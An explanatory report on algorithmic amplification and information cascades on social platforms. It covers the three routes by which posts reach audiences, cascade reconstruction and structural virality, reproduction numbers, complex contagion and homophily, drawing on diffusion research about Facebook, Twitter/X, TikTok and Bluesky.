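# Algorithmic amplification and information cascades on social platforms: what diffusion research shows about reach

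## How a post reaches people on a social platform

Algorithmic amplification is the exposure that a post, or a kind of post, gets when software ranks what people see, compared with the exposure it would get under another specified arrangement. It is part of the study of diffusion, which examines how news, rumours, products and habits spread through a population. On platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X, researchers can sometimes follow that spread post by post, and much of their work concerns posts that are false, hateful or enraging. When such a post reaches millions of viewers, people often say that it went viral, meaning that users passed it along, or that the algorithm pushed it, meaning that the company's software selected it. A post can become popular in either way, in both, or simply because an account with a huge following published it.

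### Three routes to an audience

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* distinguishes three ways a post can travel: by subscription, through the network of users, and by algorithm. A hypothetical example illustrates the differences. Ana, who has 2,000 followers, wrongly posts that her town's tap water is contaminated.

Ana's followers are the first audience for her post, but only some of them will see it. Most people have more posts in their feeds than they look at. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016. The order of posts therefore matters even when a feed contains only followed accounts. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, so Ana's post moves down as newer ones arrive. In a ranked feed, a recommender system chooses and orders the posts, usually by predicted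 engagement. Engagement means anything a user does with a post that the platform records, whether friendly or not, such as liking it, replying to it, sharing it or lingering on it. According to PPC Land (2026), the ranking code that X published in January 2026 predicts 15 actions for each post, including lingering on it, blocking its author and reporting it.

A post takes the second route when a follower shares it with their own followers, who can share it in turn. The original post and all the shares that descend from it form a tree, which researchers call a cascade. (Economists use "information cascade" to mean people copying earlier choices instead of using their own information, which this report calls herding.) Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) analysed about a billion cases of someone introducing a link on Twitter in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*. They note that over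 99% of cascades end within one generation, and in their data "viral hits" occurred at a rate of about one in a million. They also warn against inferring the route from the size of the audience, because a post can become very popular through broadcast, where most people get it directly from one source with a large following. Researchers need the shape of the tree to distinguish broadcast from long chains of sharing.

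By the third route, Ana's post can reach people who have no tie to her. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how X's 2025 code assembles its main feed, For You. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, whom it finds through models of the user's interests and interactions. It then predicts how the user will engage with each candidate. Filters before and after that step remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and the system mixes the remaining posts with advertisements. If Ana's post appears in the feed of someone who does not follow her, it is called an out-of-network post.

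Out-of-network posts, those by authors a user does not follow, include shares as well as recommendations. When someone shares a post, most of their followers do not follow its original author. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, found unfollowed authors even in the chronological feed, because the data listed the original author of each retweet. A count of out-of-network posts therefore overstates the recommender's role unless the researcher first excludes shares.

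### Four ways to count the same post

Suppose that the platform's records for Ana's post look like this. Each viewer appears once, under whichever route came first.

| Route | People shown the post | Showings | Likes | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following Ana | 600 | 900 | 240 | 20 |
| Someone else's share | 1,400 | 1,800 | 260 | 10 |
| Recommender | 8,000 | 8,300 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 11,000 | 540 | 30 |

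The post's reach, the number of different people who were shown it, is 10,000. Its impressions, which count every showing, number 11,000 because some people were shown it more than once. The recommender supplied 80% of the reach but only about 7% of the likes, since strangers mostly scrolled past, while Ana's neighbours cared a great deal about their water. The cascade consists of 31 posts, the original and 30 shares, so a researcher who has only the cascade cannot see the 8,000 strangers. If another post in the same town reached only 2,000 people but got 600 likes, it would rank above Ana's on any list of the most-liked posts.

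Rankings by engagement and by reach also differ in real data. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, long offered a tool, CrowdTangle, that tracked which posts from Facebook Pages drew the most likes, comments and reshares. Meta's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) presented a list ranked by audience alongside it, and many of the top Pages on that list posted about pets, cooking, family and "relatable viral content". Ranking by reach ignores repeat views. In *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021), The Markup objected that Meta's top-20 lists counted each person once, so a website a user saw once in three months counted as much as one the same user saw repeatedly.

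A person can be shown a post without reading it. According to the companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a view occurs when a post covers at least half the screen for at least a quarter of a second, and a video need not play. Someone who scrolls past the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer. Meta also credits views of reshares to the original post, so its totals are useful for measuring reach but don't show how many views came through reshares.

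### From following to recommendation

In the 2000s neither Facebook nor Twitter let users reshare a post in the feed, so a post reached only the people who had subscribed to its author. The share button made cascades possible. Twitter then ran almost purely on following and sharing until 2016, when it introduced a ranked feed. TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, built its main feed on predicted interest instead of social ties. Meta responded with Reels, short videos from strangers, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021.

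The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which decided an antitrust case in Meta's favour, gives several reasons why recommended posts displaced friends' posts. Meta faced competition from TikTok. Recommended videos became more competitive with friends' posts as mobile data got faster and cheaper and AI got better at searching millions of videos for one a user would watch. Users also moved their conversations with friends into group chats, their friend lists went stale, and they posted less in public. This left Meta with fewer friends' posts to show, and one internal document described the company as running out of such "inventory".

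Posts in the categories "unconnected" and "other" made up 9.5% of views in Facebook's US feed in the second quarter of 2021, according to company figures reported in *What content is popular on Facebook?* (Zuckerman, 2021). In the same quarter of 2026, they made up 50.4%, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). The share clearly rose, though Meta cautions that changes in its methods can make comparisons over time imperfect.

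### The mix on each platform today

TikTok relies most on recommendation. The court found that people spend more than 70% of their time on the app in its For You feed. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) points out that reach is only weakly related to an author's follower count, because most views come from that feed. Views also vary widely within a single account. In a 2022 study cited by the Knight First Amendment Institute, an account's most viewed TikTok video had on average 64 times as many views as its median one.

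Instagram has mostly moved to the same model. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans spend 7% of their time on Instagram viewing friends' content and most of their time there watching Reels, which come entirely from accounts the user does not follow. On Facebook, they spend 17% of their time on friends' content. These numbers come largely from Meta's own records, and Meta had a legal interest in showing that its apps were no longer mainly about friends.

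Meta's public report gives a different picture of Facebook. In the second quarter of 2026, 49.6% of views in the US feed came from friends, joined groups and followed accounts, 36.6% from recommended posts, and 13.8% from "other" sources. These figures are compatible with the court's because the court's percentage measures time across the whole app and counts only friends, while Meta's measures views in the main feed and also counts groups and followed accounts. A quoted share of "recommended content" is therefore unclear unless the measure is given with it.

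YouTube videos reach people through both subscriptions and recommendations. Little sharing happens inside the platform, and people who pass a video on tend to do so by text message or in another app. There is no recent public percentage comparable to Meta's, but an older YouTube estimate, repeated by Harvard's Belfer Center, attributed over 70% of views to recommendations.

X still uses all three routes heavily. For You draws on both followed accounts and strangers, and reposts carry posts further. The mix of sources among the 1,700 candidates can differ from the mix a user sees, because X ranks and filters the candidates first, and it adjusts those steps often. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that in July 2026 X raised the visibility of posts between people who follow each other, after its head of product said the algorithm had been missing this information.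 A reading of the code from December 2026 by one user, Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, indicates that X can test new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers on strangers who read the post's language.

X's Following tab has not been chronological by default since November 2025, when X's AI model, Grok, began ranking it. Users can switch back through a menu, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches Following Feed On X*, but PiunikaWeb's *X Following feed not in chronological order* (2026) describes an unsuccessful search for the option on an Android phone in February 2026. The For You tab also draws on a wider pool of posts, as *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes, so comparing it with even a chronological Following tab mixes the effect of ranking with the effect of adding posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

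Bluesky, a smaller network, has a chronological feed by default. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (2026) examined 173 million interactions by 1.1 million users and found that 74.5% involved posts that a followed account had written or reshared. Even without a ranked feed as the default, about a quarter of interactions involved posts that reached users some other way.

### What counts as harmful content

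Researchers who study amplification use "harmful content" to mean several things: false claims, hate, material that promotes self-harm or violence, and out-group hostility, which is contempt or anger towards a rival political or social group. These categories only partly overlap, so a result about one is weak evidence about the others. Ana's post, for example, is false but not hateful, and she may well believe it, while sneering at the other party is legal and common.

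According to Bekavac and Mayer's summary, the European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce risks including illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors, and must offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Under its own policies, Meta removes graphic violence, hate speech and fake COVID cures, and ranks some other objectionable posts lower so that fewer people see them.

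Studies usually measure a stand-in for harm that they can count across thousands or millions of posts. For misinformation, the common choice is a link to a low-credibility source, a website that raters judge to publish false or misleading claims often. This counts the site's accurate articles as misinformation and misses every false claim that comes without a link. It can miss a great deal, since 98.9% of US Facebook feed views in the second quarter of 2026 involved no link to an outside site. Such a study would miss Ana's post. Other researchers start from particular claims. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used 18 automated accounts to record exposure to rumours about the 2022 US midterm elections. This is closer to measuring harm itself, but it covers only one event and a few artificial users.

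### Taking apart "the algorithm spread it"

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, software and users together shape how a harmful post spreads, though people who argue about such posts tend to blame one or the other. Users respond to what the feed shows them, the ranking responds to what users do, and people who post adapt to both. Researchers are not close to observing these loops in full, according to the essay. The claim is easier to test when split into separate questions, each with its own evidence.

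1. How did the post travel? For Ana's post the platform's records answer this directly. Outsiders usually have to reconstruct the path from public shares, which leave out everyone who looked and did nothing.
2. Does its content or its network explain the spread? A water scare may travel because it is alarming, or because Ana's followers all live in one town and know each other. Comparing it with her other posts, and with true posts of the same kind, helps to separate the two.
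3. What did ranking add? The 8,000 strangers in the table are not the answer. Some of them might have met the post through later shares, and a chronological feed would have shown it to a different set of followers. The answer depends on the baseline, the feed or rule that serves as the comparison.
4. What did the exposure do? Ten thousand people had the claim on their screens. How many believed it, or bought bottled water because of it, is a separate matter, and neither reach nor likes can settle it.
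5. What would have reduced the spread or the damage? Ranking the post lower would have affected mainly the strangers. Making it harder to share would have affected the 1,400 people who saw it through others, and neither change would have done much about the 600 followers who got it from Ana.

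## Reconstructing the path a post took

To tell a broadcast from a long chain of sharing, researchers have to identify each share's parent, the earlier post or share that led to it. Linking every share to its parent produces the cascade tree, with the original post at its root. Public records usually include the account, the time and the original post for each share, but not the parent, so researchers have to guess part of the tree.

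### Finding each share's parent

Suppose Ana posts the tap-water warning at 9:00. Ben, who follows Ana, shares it at 11:50. Cleo, who follows them both, shares it at 12:00. Cleo could have seen Ana's post that morning or Ben's share ten minutes earlier. As *Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse?* (2020) explains, Twitter's data named only the person retweeting and the original author. A tree drawn from such data alone connects Ben, Cleo and everyone who shares the post later directly to Ana, which makes any cascade look like a broadcast.

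Timestamps and follower lists narrow the choice. Cleo's parent must have posted before 12:00 and, if people share only what they see from accounts they follow, must be someone Cleo follows. The usual rule picks whichever of these people posted last, here Ben. Goel and colleagues used this rule in their 2016 study of Twitter when a post credited nobody. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goel, Watts and Goldstein, 2012) instead picked the contact who posted first, here Ana, when it had to infer the parent.

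Without follower lists, timestamps rule out few of the paths a post could have taken. *#DebateNight* (2018), a study of bots on Twitter during a US presidential debate, treats every tree of who shared from whom as possible if it fits the order of the posts. An original post and nine shares already allow 362,880 trees, because the second share has two candidate parents, the third has three, and so on up to nine. The study therefore estimates each user's influence across all the possible trees, giving more weight to those in which people share quickly and from influential accounts.

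Goel and colleagues estimated that they found the right parent about 95% of the time. In three quarters of cases the user had pressed Twitter's retweet button or credited someone by name, and the researchers treated those parents as almost certainly correct. For the remaining quarter they used the latest-contact rule, which was right 79% of the time when they tested it on official retweets. These estimates are for Twitter in 2011 and 2012, when a timeline showed only posts and retweets from accounts the user followed.

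A platform's own records remove some of the guesswork. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) rebuilt about a billion trees from Meta's data on whose share button each user clicked. Even so, Cleo might notice the warning because of Ben but click the button on Ana's post, and the data would then link her share to Ana. Someone who copies the text into a new post leaves no link.

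Shares that come from recommendations are harder to trace. If the recommender shows Ana's post to Dario, who follows none of the earlier sharers, and he shares it, nothing public shows how the post reached him. The rule that Goel and colleagues used makes Dario the root of a new tree, which splits one cascade into two smaller ones. The platform's own crediting makes Dario look like one of Ana's direct followers.

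Most trees also include each account only once. *Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse?*, for instance, assumes that only a user's first retweet of a post reflects someone else's influence. *Attentional DoS* (2026) searches a year of X data for accounts that repeatedly repost the same post, a tactic that these trees can't show.

### Measuring the shape

The size of a cascade is the number of posts in it, 31 in Ana's case. González-Bailón and colleagues leave out the original, so they would count 30. Depth is the number of steps from the original to the furthest share. Breadth is the largest number of shares at any single depth. If the 10 later shares of Ana's post all came directly from the first 20, the tree has a depth of 2 and a breadth of 20.

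Structural virality, which Goel and colleagues adapted from a measure in mathematical chemistry, is the average distance between all pairs of accounts in the tree:

v = (sum of the distances over all ordered pairs) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of accounts, and the distance between two accounts is the number of links on the shortest path between them. "Ordered" means the sum counts each pair twice, once in each direction. In a star of seven accounts, where six people share directly from one source, there are 12 ordered pairs at distance 1, between the source and a sharer, and 30 at distance 2, between two sharers. The distances add to 72, and dividing by 7 × 6 gives 1.71. Other arrangements of seven accounts give higher values.

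| Shape | Depth | Breadth | Sum of distances | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star: six direct shares | 1 | 6 | 72 | 1.71 |
| Branching tree: two direct shares, each with two more | 2 | 4 | 96 | 2.29 |
| Chain: each account shares from the one before | 6 | 1 | 112 | 2.67 |

The differences are small because the trees are small. A star never scores above 2, however many people share from the single source, whereas a chain of 100 accounts scores almost 34. It therefore makes most sense to compare cascades of similar size.

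Depth alone is easier to compute, but one long branch can distort it. A post with 1,000 direct shares, one of which starts a chain of nine more, has a depth of 10. That suggests viral spread, yet nearly everyone got the post from the same source, and its structural virality is only 2.09. Averaging the depth of all shares fixes this case but fails when a post passes through a long chain before a celebrity shares it, because most sharers are then far from the original even though they got it from one person. Goel and colleagues concede that structural virality can also mislead, since two big broadcasts joined by a long path get a high score. This mattered little in their Twitter data, where three alternative measures gave similar results.

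A graph of shares over time can't replace the tree. *This is Viral* (Goel, 2013) shows six real cascades, ranging from a pure broadcast to a many-branched tree, and all of them grow rapidly. In the 2016 study, the growth curves of the least and most viral cascades in the sample had almost the same shape. Rapid growth within hours is therefore evidence that a post was popular, but not that it spread from person to person.

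### When the rule changes the tree

In *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) tested how much results depend on the rule for choosing parents. Their method gives every earlier sharer some probability of being the parent. It assumes that people are more likely to share from accounts with many followers and from recent posts.

probability = γ × (follower share) + (1 − γ) × (recency share)

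The follower share is a candidate's follower count divided by the total for all candidates. The recency share is calculated the same way, using a weight that falls as the candidate's post gets older. The researcher chooses γ, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose Ana has 2,000 followers and Ben has 500. Based on followers alone, Ben has a 20% chance of being the parent of Cleo's share. Based on recency alone, his chance is more than 99% if the weight falls with the square of the elapsed time, because he shared the post ten minutes before Cleo did and Ana shared it three hours before. If γ, the weight given to followers, is 0.25, Ben's chance is 80%, and if it is 0.75, his chance is 40%. The data don't show which setting is right.

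DeVerna and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 Twitter cascades about the 2022 US midterm elections and 4,710 Bluesky cascades. They ranked accounts by reshares received, first crediting every reshare to the original poster and then using the rebuilt trees. The correlation between the two rankings (1 would mean they were identical) was between 0.45 and 0.61 on Bluesky and only between 0.19 and 0.33 on Twitter. The two lists of the most influential 5% of Twitter accounts overlapped by about 10%. The accounts on a list of "superspreaders" can therefore be quite different depending on how reshares are credited, which readers are rarely told.

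The researchers also rebuilt over 40,000 cascades from a well-known study of true and false news, which had used follower lists to reconstruct them. For cascades of more than about 100 posts, fewer than a fifth of the links found by either method appeared in both. Weighting recency more heavily produced deeper trees with higher structural virality, while weighting followers more heavily produced broader ones.

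Some of this disagreement comes from the test itself, because the new method ignores who follows whom and so allows parents that a follower list would exclude. DeVerna and colleagues do not present the new method as more accurate, and nobody has a record of the true paths to check either method against. A cascade's size is more reliable than its shape, at least where each share names the original post, because counting shares doesn't require guessing parents.

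### How real cascades look

Most things people try to spread online spread little or not at all. Goel, Watts and Goldstein compared seven cases: news links and video links on Twitter, a Yahoo kindness campaign, a tool for watching videos together, an online game, a Facebook quiz about friends' politics, and a paid phone service. They counted anyone who posted the link or took up the product as an adopter. Depending on the case, 73% to 96% of cascades consisted of one adopter whom nobody copied, and the mean cascade size was 1.1 to 1.4 adopters. Between 94% and 99% of adopters had either started independently or copied someone who had.

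Faulty reconstruction can't explain this result, because the kindness campaign and the game gave each user a personal link that recorded who had brought in whom. In the campaign, 99% of adoptions fell within one step, and in the game 97% did. In every case, cascades of more than ten people accounted for less than 10% of adoptions, whereas a few epidemics can account for most infections with a disease.

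Researchers needed a much larger sample to see what the rare big cascades look like. The 2016 study by Goel, Anderson, Hofman and Watts covered a billion cascades of links to popular news, video, picture and petition sites, posted on Twitter from July 2011 to June 2012. The cascades averaged 1.3 posts. Roughly one in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000. That left 219,855 cascades of at least 100 posts to study in detail.

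These large cascades took almost every shape between the two extremes. In a sample of cascades with 100 to 1,000 posts, structural virality ran from about 2, a nearly pure broadcast, to 34. Such a continuous range doesn't fit the popular idea of a tipping point separating viral posts from everything else. A cascade's size was also a very poor predictor of its shape.

| Content | Correlation between size and structural virality | Median structural virality |
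|---|---|---|
| Pictures and videos | About 0 | Below 3, even for cascades of 10,000 or more |
| Petitions | 0.04 | Between 7 and 8 |
| News | 0.2 | About 3 at 100 posts, below 8 at 3,000 |

The biggest cascades mostly don't have the highest structural virality, as they would if posts usually became popular through long chains. From this, and from the low structural virality overall, Goel and colleagues conclude that if popularity depends consistently on any one feature, it is the size of the largest broadcast. They suspect that celebrities with tens of millions of followers drive the spread of pictures and videos, while petitions have fewer such outlets and so rely more on chains. Their conclusion is about typical cascades, and their data also contained hundreds that spread from person to person over many steps.

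They then tried to reproduce these patterns by simulating a contagion among 25 million accounts, with about a billion cascades for each setting. When links between accounts were random and every post was equally contagious, cascades clustered around one size, unlike the real ones. When contagiousness varied, a few cascades became very large, but only by spreading through many generations, so size and structural virality rose together. A network with a few enormously popular accounts produced cascades much closer to the real ones. When each share led to about 0.5 more on average, this model matched how often real cascades became large, their mean structural virality of about 5, and the weak link between size and structural virality.

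Even in that simulation, cascades of any given size varied far less in shape than real ones. Making some posts more contagious than others produced bigger cascades, but those of equal size were no more varied. The study does not establish what causes the variety in real cascades.

Facebook data show a similar tendency toward broadcast and include view counts, which the Twitter studies lacked. González-Bailón and colleagues examined every post that US adults shared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Only 1.2% of these posts reached 100 shares, but they received 54.5% of all views. Even most of these large cascades had a depth below 5 and a breadth below 100.

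Pages, the public profiles that celebrities, brands and news outlets use, started more than half of these large cascades. A Page can have unlimited followers, while a user can have at most 5,000 friends. Among posts with at least 100 shares, 24.4% of those from Pages reached 100,000 views, compared with 8.2% of those from users. The gap disappeared at a million views, which 1.8% of Page posts and 1.9% of user posts reached. Posts that fact-checkers had rated false relied more on long chains than posts generally did, which matters when comparing true and false news.

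### The reproduction number

The simplest model of sharing comes from the study of disease. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further shares that one share causes:

R = viewers per share × chance that a viewer shares

If each share reaches 100 viewers and 0.9% of them share the post in turn, then R, the average number of new shares per share, is 0.9. The original post leads on average to 0.9 shares, those lead to 0.81, and those to 0.73. For any R below 1, the total 1 + R + R² + … equals 1/(1 − R), so the mean cascade size here is 10. A typical cascade is much smaller, because a minority of large cascades pulls up the mean. If viewers decide independently, about 40% of posts get no shares.

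Now suppose that a recommender also shows each share to 50 strangers, who are less interested and share only 0.4% of the time. They add 0.2 to R, raising it to 1.1, so each generation of shares is on average 10% larger than the one before. The formula no longer applies. Roughly four in five such cascades would still end early by chance, but the rest would grow until they ran short of people who had not seen the post.

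The effect of those strangers depends heavily on where R started. If R had started at 0.2 instead of 0.9, the same addition would have raised the mean size only from 1.25 to 1.67. A modest boost from a recommender can therefore make a very large difference to a post that was already close to sustaining itself and almost none to one with a low R.

Ana's cascade shows why a big audience at the start can matter more than R. Of the 30 shares, 20 came directly from her original post and 10 came from later shares, so R is 10/30, or about 0.33. The formula gives a mean size of only 1.5 because it applies the same R to the original post as to later shares. With the 20 direct shares included, the expected size is 1 + 20/(1 − R), which is 31, the cascade's actual size. If twice as many followers had shared the original, the expected size would have been 61 with the same R.

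In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) tested whether R stays steady from one generation of shares to the next. They used 7,736 cascades about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 39,547 cascades of web links from 2010. R was roughly constant after the first generations, at 0.46 for the referendum and 0.90 for the links. The 0.90 is probably too high for an ordinary link, because the sample favoured popular links and left out every post that nobody shared. In the billion cascades that Goel and colleagues collected, the mean size of 1.3 corresponds to an R of about 0.23.

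A long chain does not prove that R was above 1, either. Some email chain letters passed through hundreds of generations of recipients, yet Goel and colleagues report that an earlier analysis put their R at about 0.99, just below the threshold. Gleeson and colleagues explain that this kind of model fits once it accounts for observers' tendency to find the chains that survived and miss those that stopped immediately.

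The model treats the chance of sharing as fixed, but it varies. Gleeson and colleagues matched the data better by assuming that people who follow more accounts are less likely to share any one post, because their attention is divided. A post's position on the screen also matters. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a Bluesky feed of academic papers, counted 5,201 likes and 1,046 reposts made within 30 seconds of someone opening the feed, and found that the rate depended strongly on how high the post appeared.

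The figure of 100 viewers per share is an average over many accounts with small audiences and a few with huge ones, so it doesn't describe most real shares. Friends' audiences also overlap, so later shares increasingly reach people who have already seen the post. The model leaves out time, so its result is the same whether a cascade takes an hour or a month.

Ranking also complicates this because it can change both parts of R while the post is spreading. Early engagement may lead the recommender to show the post to more people, who may be less interested than the first viewers. The recommender can also show a post to strangers because others lingered on it or liked it, even if no one shared it. The 8,000 strangers who saw Ana's post didn't share it, so they greatly increased its reach without adding to R.

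### Feeds that run on recommendation

The evidence for broadcast comes mainly from feeds built on following. Even in the Facebook study, the 2020 feed contained only advertisements and posts from friends, groups and followed accounts. Those findings do not apply directly to a platform such as TikTok. According to *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the For You feed depends almost exclusively on how users interact with the app. The researchers gave bots different interests and recorded what TikTok showed them, a method that does not require a cascade tree.

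Most exposure probably remains shallow on platforms that use recommenders. A recommender that shows a video to a million people produces something close to a broadcast, with each viewer one step from the source. On Twitter in 2012, the broadcaster needed a large following for this, but on TikTok an account with few followers can get the same audience if the ranking selects its video. Structural virality calculated from shares can't distinguish these cases or detect a recommender that found new viewers in many small rounds.

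*Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) compares two feeds in a simulation of a TikTok-like network, where any message could reach anyone. One feed put the newest messages first, and the other put popular messages first. Ranking by popularity raised the typical number of simulated users who saw a message from 10.2 to 4,563 and the number who reshared it from 1.21 to 39, so exposure grew far more than sharing. The average quality of the messages that spread varied widely between ten runs with identical settings, so chance early in a run could decide what everyone saw. Real users and ranking systems are more complicated, but the result suggests that a post's huge reach does not prove its content was unusually contagious.

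On X, researchers still use follower lists to infer how a post spread. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) assigns each repost to the followed account that had shared the post most recently, and computes the depth, breadth and structural virality of the resulting tree every 15 minutes. The tree omits reposts that users later deleted. DeVerna and colleagues estimate that half or more of the For You feed comes from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the rule must often pick the wrong parent or find none. When a study compares posts, using the same rule for all of them may cancel part of this error, but not if X recommends some of those posts more often than others.

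Follower lists are more informative on Bluesky, where about three quarters of interactions involve posts that a followed account wrote or reshared. In June 2025, the developers behind Parakeet, third-party server software for Bluesky, added an optional "via" reference to the records of likes and reposts. If apps use it to record which repost led a user to a post, researchers could read some parents directly instead of inferring them.

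## Working out what the network contributed

A cascade tree links each share to a parent, and the reproduction number counts that parent as the cause. This can overstate how much the connection between the two people mattered. Suppose Cleo shares Ana's tap-water warning just after Ben does. Seeing it once may have been enough to convince her, or she may have needed to see it from both Ana and Ben. She may have assumed that Ben had checked the story. Or she may have shared it because she drinks the same water as they do, and would have done so wherever she saw it.

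### One source or several

In a simple contagion, contact with one source can be enough, as with a cold or a football score. In a complex contagion, people need contact with two or more sources before they act. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, stress that needing several sources is different from needing several exposures. If each exposure works with probability P, the chance that at least one of E exposures works is 1 − (1 − P)^E. At P = 1%, showing someone a post 50 times gives about a 40% chance that they act, even if every showing comes from the same friend. In a complex contagion, those 50 showings count as only one source.

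Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need several sources before adopting a behavior or belief. Some actions, such as strikes, are worthwhile only when others join. A surprising claim is more credible from several people, and an odd fashion or a risky protest seems more legitimate once friends have taken it up. Emotions can also build up in a crowd.

Centola and Macy challenged the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1973 argument that things spread further through acquaintances than through close friends, because acquaintances connect groups that would otherwise be far apart. If one resident of Ana's town has a cousin in the next town, that tie is enough to carry the warning there. A boycott of water bills is harder to pass on if people join only after two of their contacts have. The cousin needs two contacts in Ana's town who have joined, and the cousin's first recruit needs one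 there in addition to the cousin, so the boycott needs at least three ties between the towns. Centola and Macy call this number of ties the width of a bridge. In their simulations, the more sources people needed, the fewer local ties could be replaced with random long ones before the spread stopped altogether.

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested the idea on 1,528 people who had signed up for an online health community. He randomly placed each person in one of two kinds of network. In the clustered networks, a person's "health buddies" were also one another's buddies, while in the random networks they mostly were not. Within each pair of networks, one clustered and one random, everyone had the same number of buddies, either six or eight. When someone registered for a health forum, each of their buddies got an email about it.

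Registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks, where an average of 54% of people registered over six trials, compared with 38% in the random ones. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after one. A third email had a smaller effect, and further emails had no significant effect. People were assigned to their positions at random, which rules out the possibility that those in the clustered networks registered more because they were more alike. But the networks had at most 144 members, and registering for a forum takes more effort than pressing a share button.

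Later models suggest that clustering helps less often than this experiment implies. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) modelled people as more likely to adopt a behaviour once enough of their contacts had adopted it. Three neighbouring adopters with six contacts each reach 14 new people in a random network but only 6 in a clustered one, although more of those 6 hear from several adopters. Even under the conditions that favoured them most, clustered networks beat random ones by at least 5% in only 22% of the combinations tested. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) had found that long ties speed up the spread if people occasionally adopt with less reinforcement than they usually need.

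Clustering helped even less when people had more contacts or stayed influential for longer. Platform users typically have far more than six contacts, which favours random ties, but their posts sink quickly in a feed, which favours clustered ones. We therefore can't tell from the model which kind of network spreads a given post better.

### Hashtags on Twitter

Romero, Meeder and Kleinberg (2011), in *Differences in the Mechanics of Information Diffusion Across Topics*, looked for complex contagion among the 500 most widely used hashtags in three billion tweets. They counted someone as a user's contact if the user had addressed at least three tweets to that person. For each hashtag they calculated p(k), the share of users who adopted it after k of their contacts had used it and before another contact did. On average p(k) peaked at two to four contacts and then declined.

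The height and shape of this curve varied by topic. For invented catchphrases such as #cantlivewithout, p(k) peaked high but then fell quickly. For political hashtags, p(k) stayed unusually close to its peak as more contacts used them, which fits the idea that people want to see others take a controversial position before they do. The first 500 users of a political hashtag were also more tightly connected, forming on average 935 triangles (sets of three people all linked to one another), compared with 384 for hashtags overall.

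These figures describe hashtags that had already succeeded. They also don't show that the contacts caused anything, since people who care about politics tend to talk to others who do.

Weng, Menczer and Ahn (2013), in *Virality Prediction and Community Structure in Social Networks*, studied both successful and unsuccessful hashtags. They divided a network of about 595,000 Twitter users into densely linked communities and checked which communities produced the first 50 tweets with each new hashtag. Most hashtags stayed concentrated in a few communities, as in simulations where people needed reinforcement or preferred what their own community used. The few that later became very popular had spread across many communities from the start, much like a simulated simple contagion.

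This early pattern helped predict success. When Weng and colleagues tried to pick the hashtags that would end up in the top 10% by number of users, about 70% of their picks were right, compared with about 10% for guessing. Their method was over three times as precise as the same method without information on communities. They deliberately left open whether reinforcement or similarity kept the other hashtags inside their communities.

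### Would they have shared it anyway?

Similar people tend to be connected, a pattern called homophily, so a post can appear to spread between friends who would each have shared it anyway. In *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) measured how misleading this can be, using the take-up of a mobile service, Yahoo! Go, among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. Adoption looked strongly contagious, as friends were two to six times as likely to adopt within two days of each other as they would have been if adoption dates were random.

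Aral and colleagues then used 46 characteristics, such as age, location, phone and pages read, to estimate how likely each user was to have a friend who had adopted. They paired each user who had such a friend with a user who was just as likely to have one but didn't. Any remaining difference in adoption between the two could be due to influence.

People with an adopting friend were about nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users in the first comparison, but only about three times as likely as their matched partners. Over the whole period, homophily accounted for just over half of the adoptions by people with adopting friends. The other 49.8% is an upper limit on influence, because matching can't remove similarities that the data don't record. *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks* (Easley, Patacchini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the estimate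 of influence shrinks further when researchers also match people on tastes inferred from their earlier adoptions.

Researchers can separate influence from unrecorded similarities between friends if something outside the network directly changes only one friend's behaviour. *Exercise contagion in a global social network* (Aral and Nicolaides, 2017) used the weather. Rain in one city keeps a runner at home without directly affecting a friend in a dry city, so any change in the friend's running points to influence. Data on about 1.1 million runners showed that exercise was contagious, but complex contagion theory didn't explain the pattern.

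An experiment is the cleanest way to separate the two. Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, ran one on Facebook for seven weeks in 2010, covering 253 million users and nearly 76 million web links. When a user's friend shared a link, Facebook randomly either allowed it to appear in the user's feed or hid every post containing it from that user. People shared 0.191% of the links they could see and 0.025% of those hidden from them, a ratio of about 7.4. About 13 of every 100 shares in the first group would therefore have happened without the feed.

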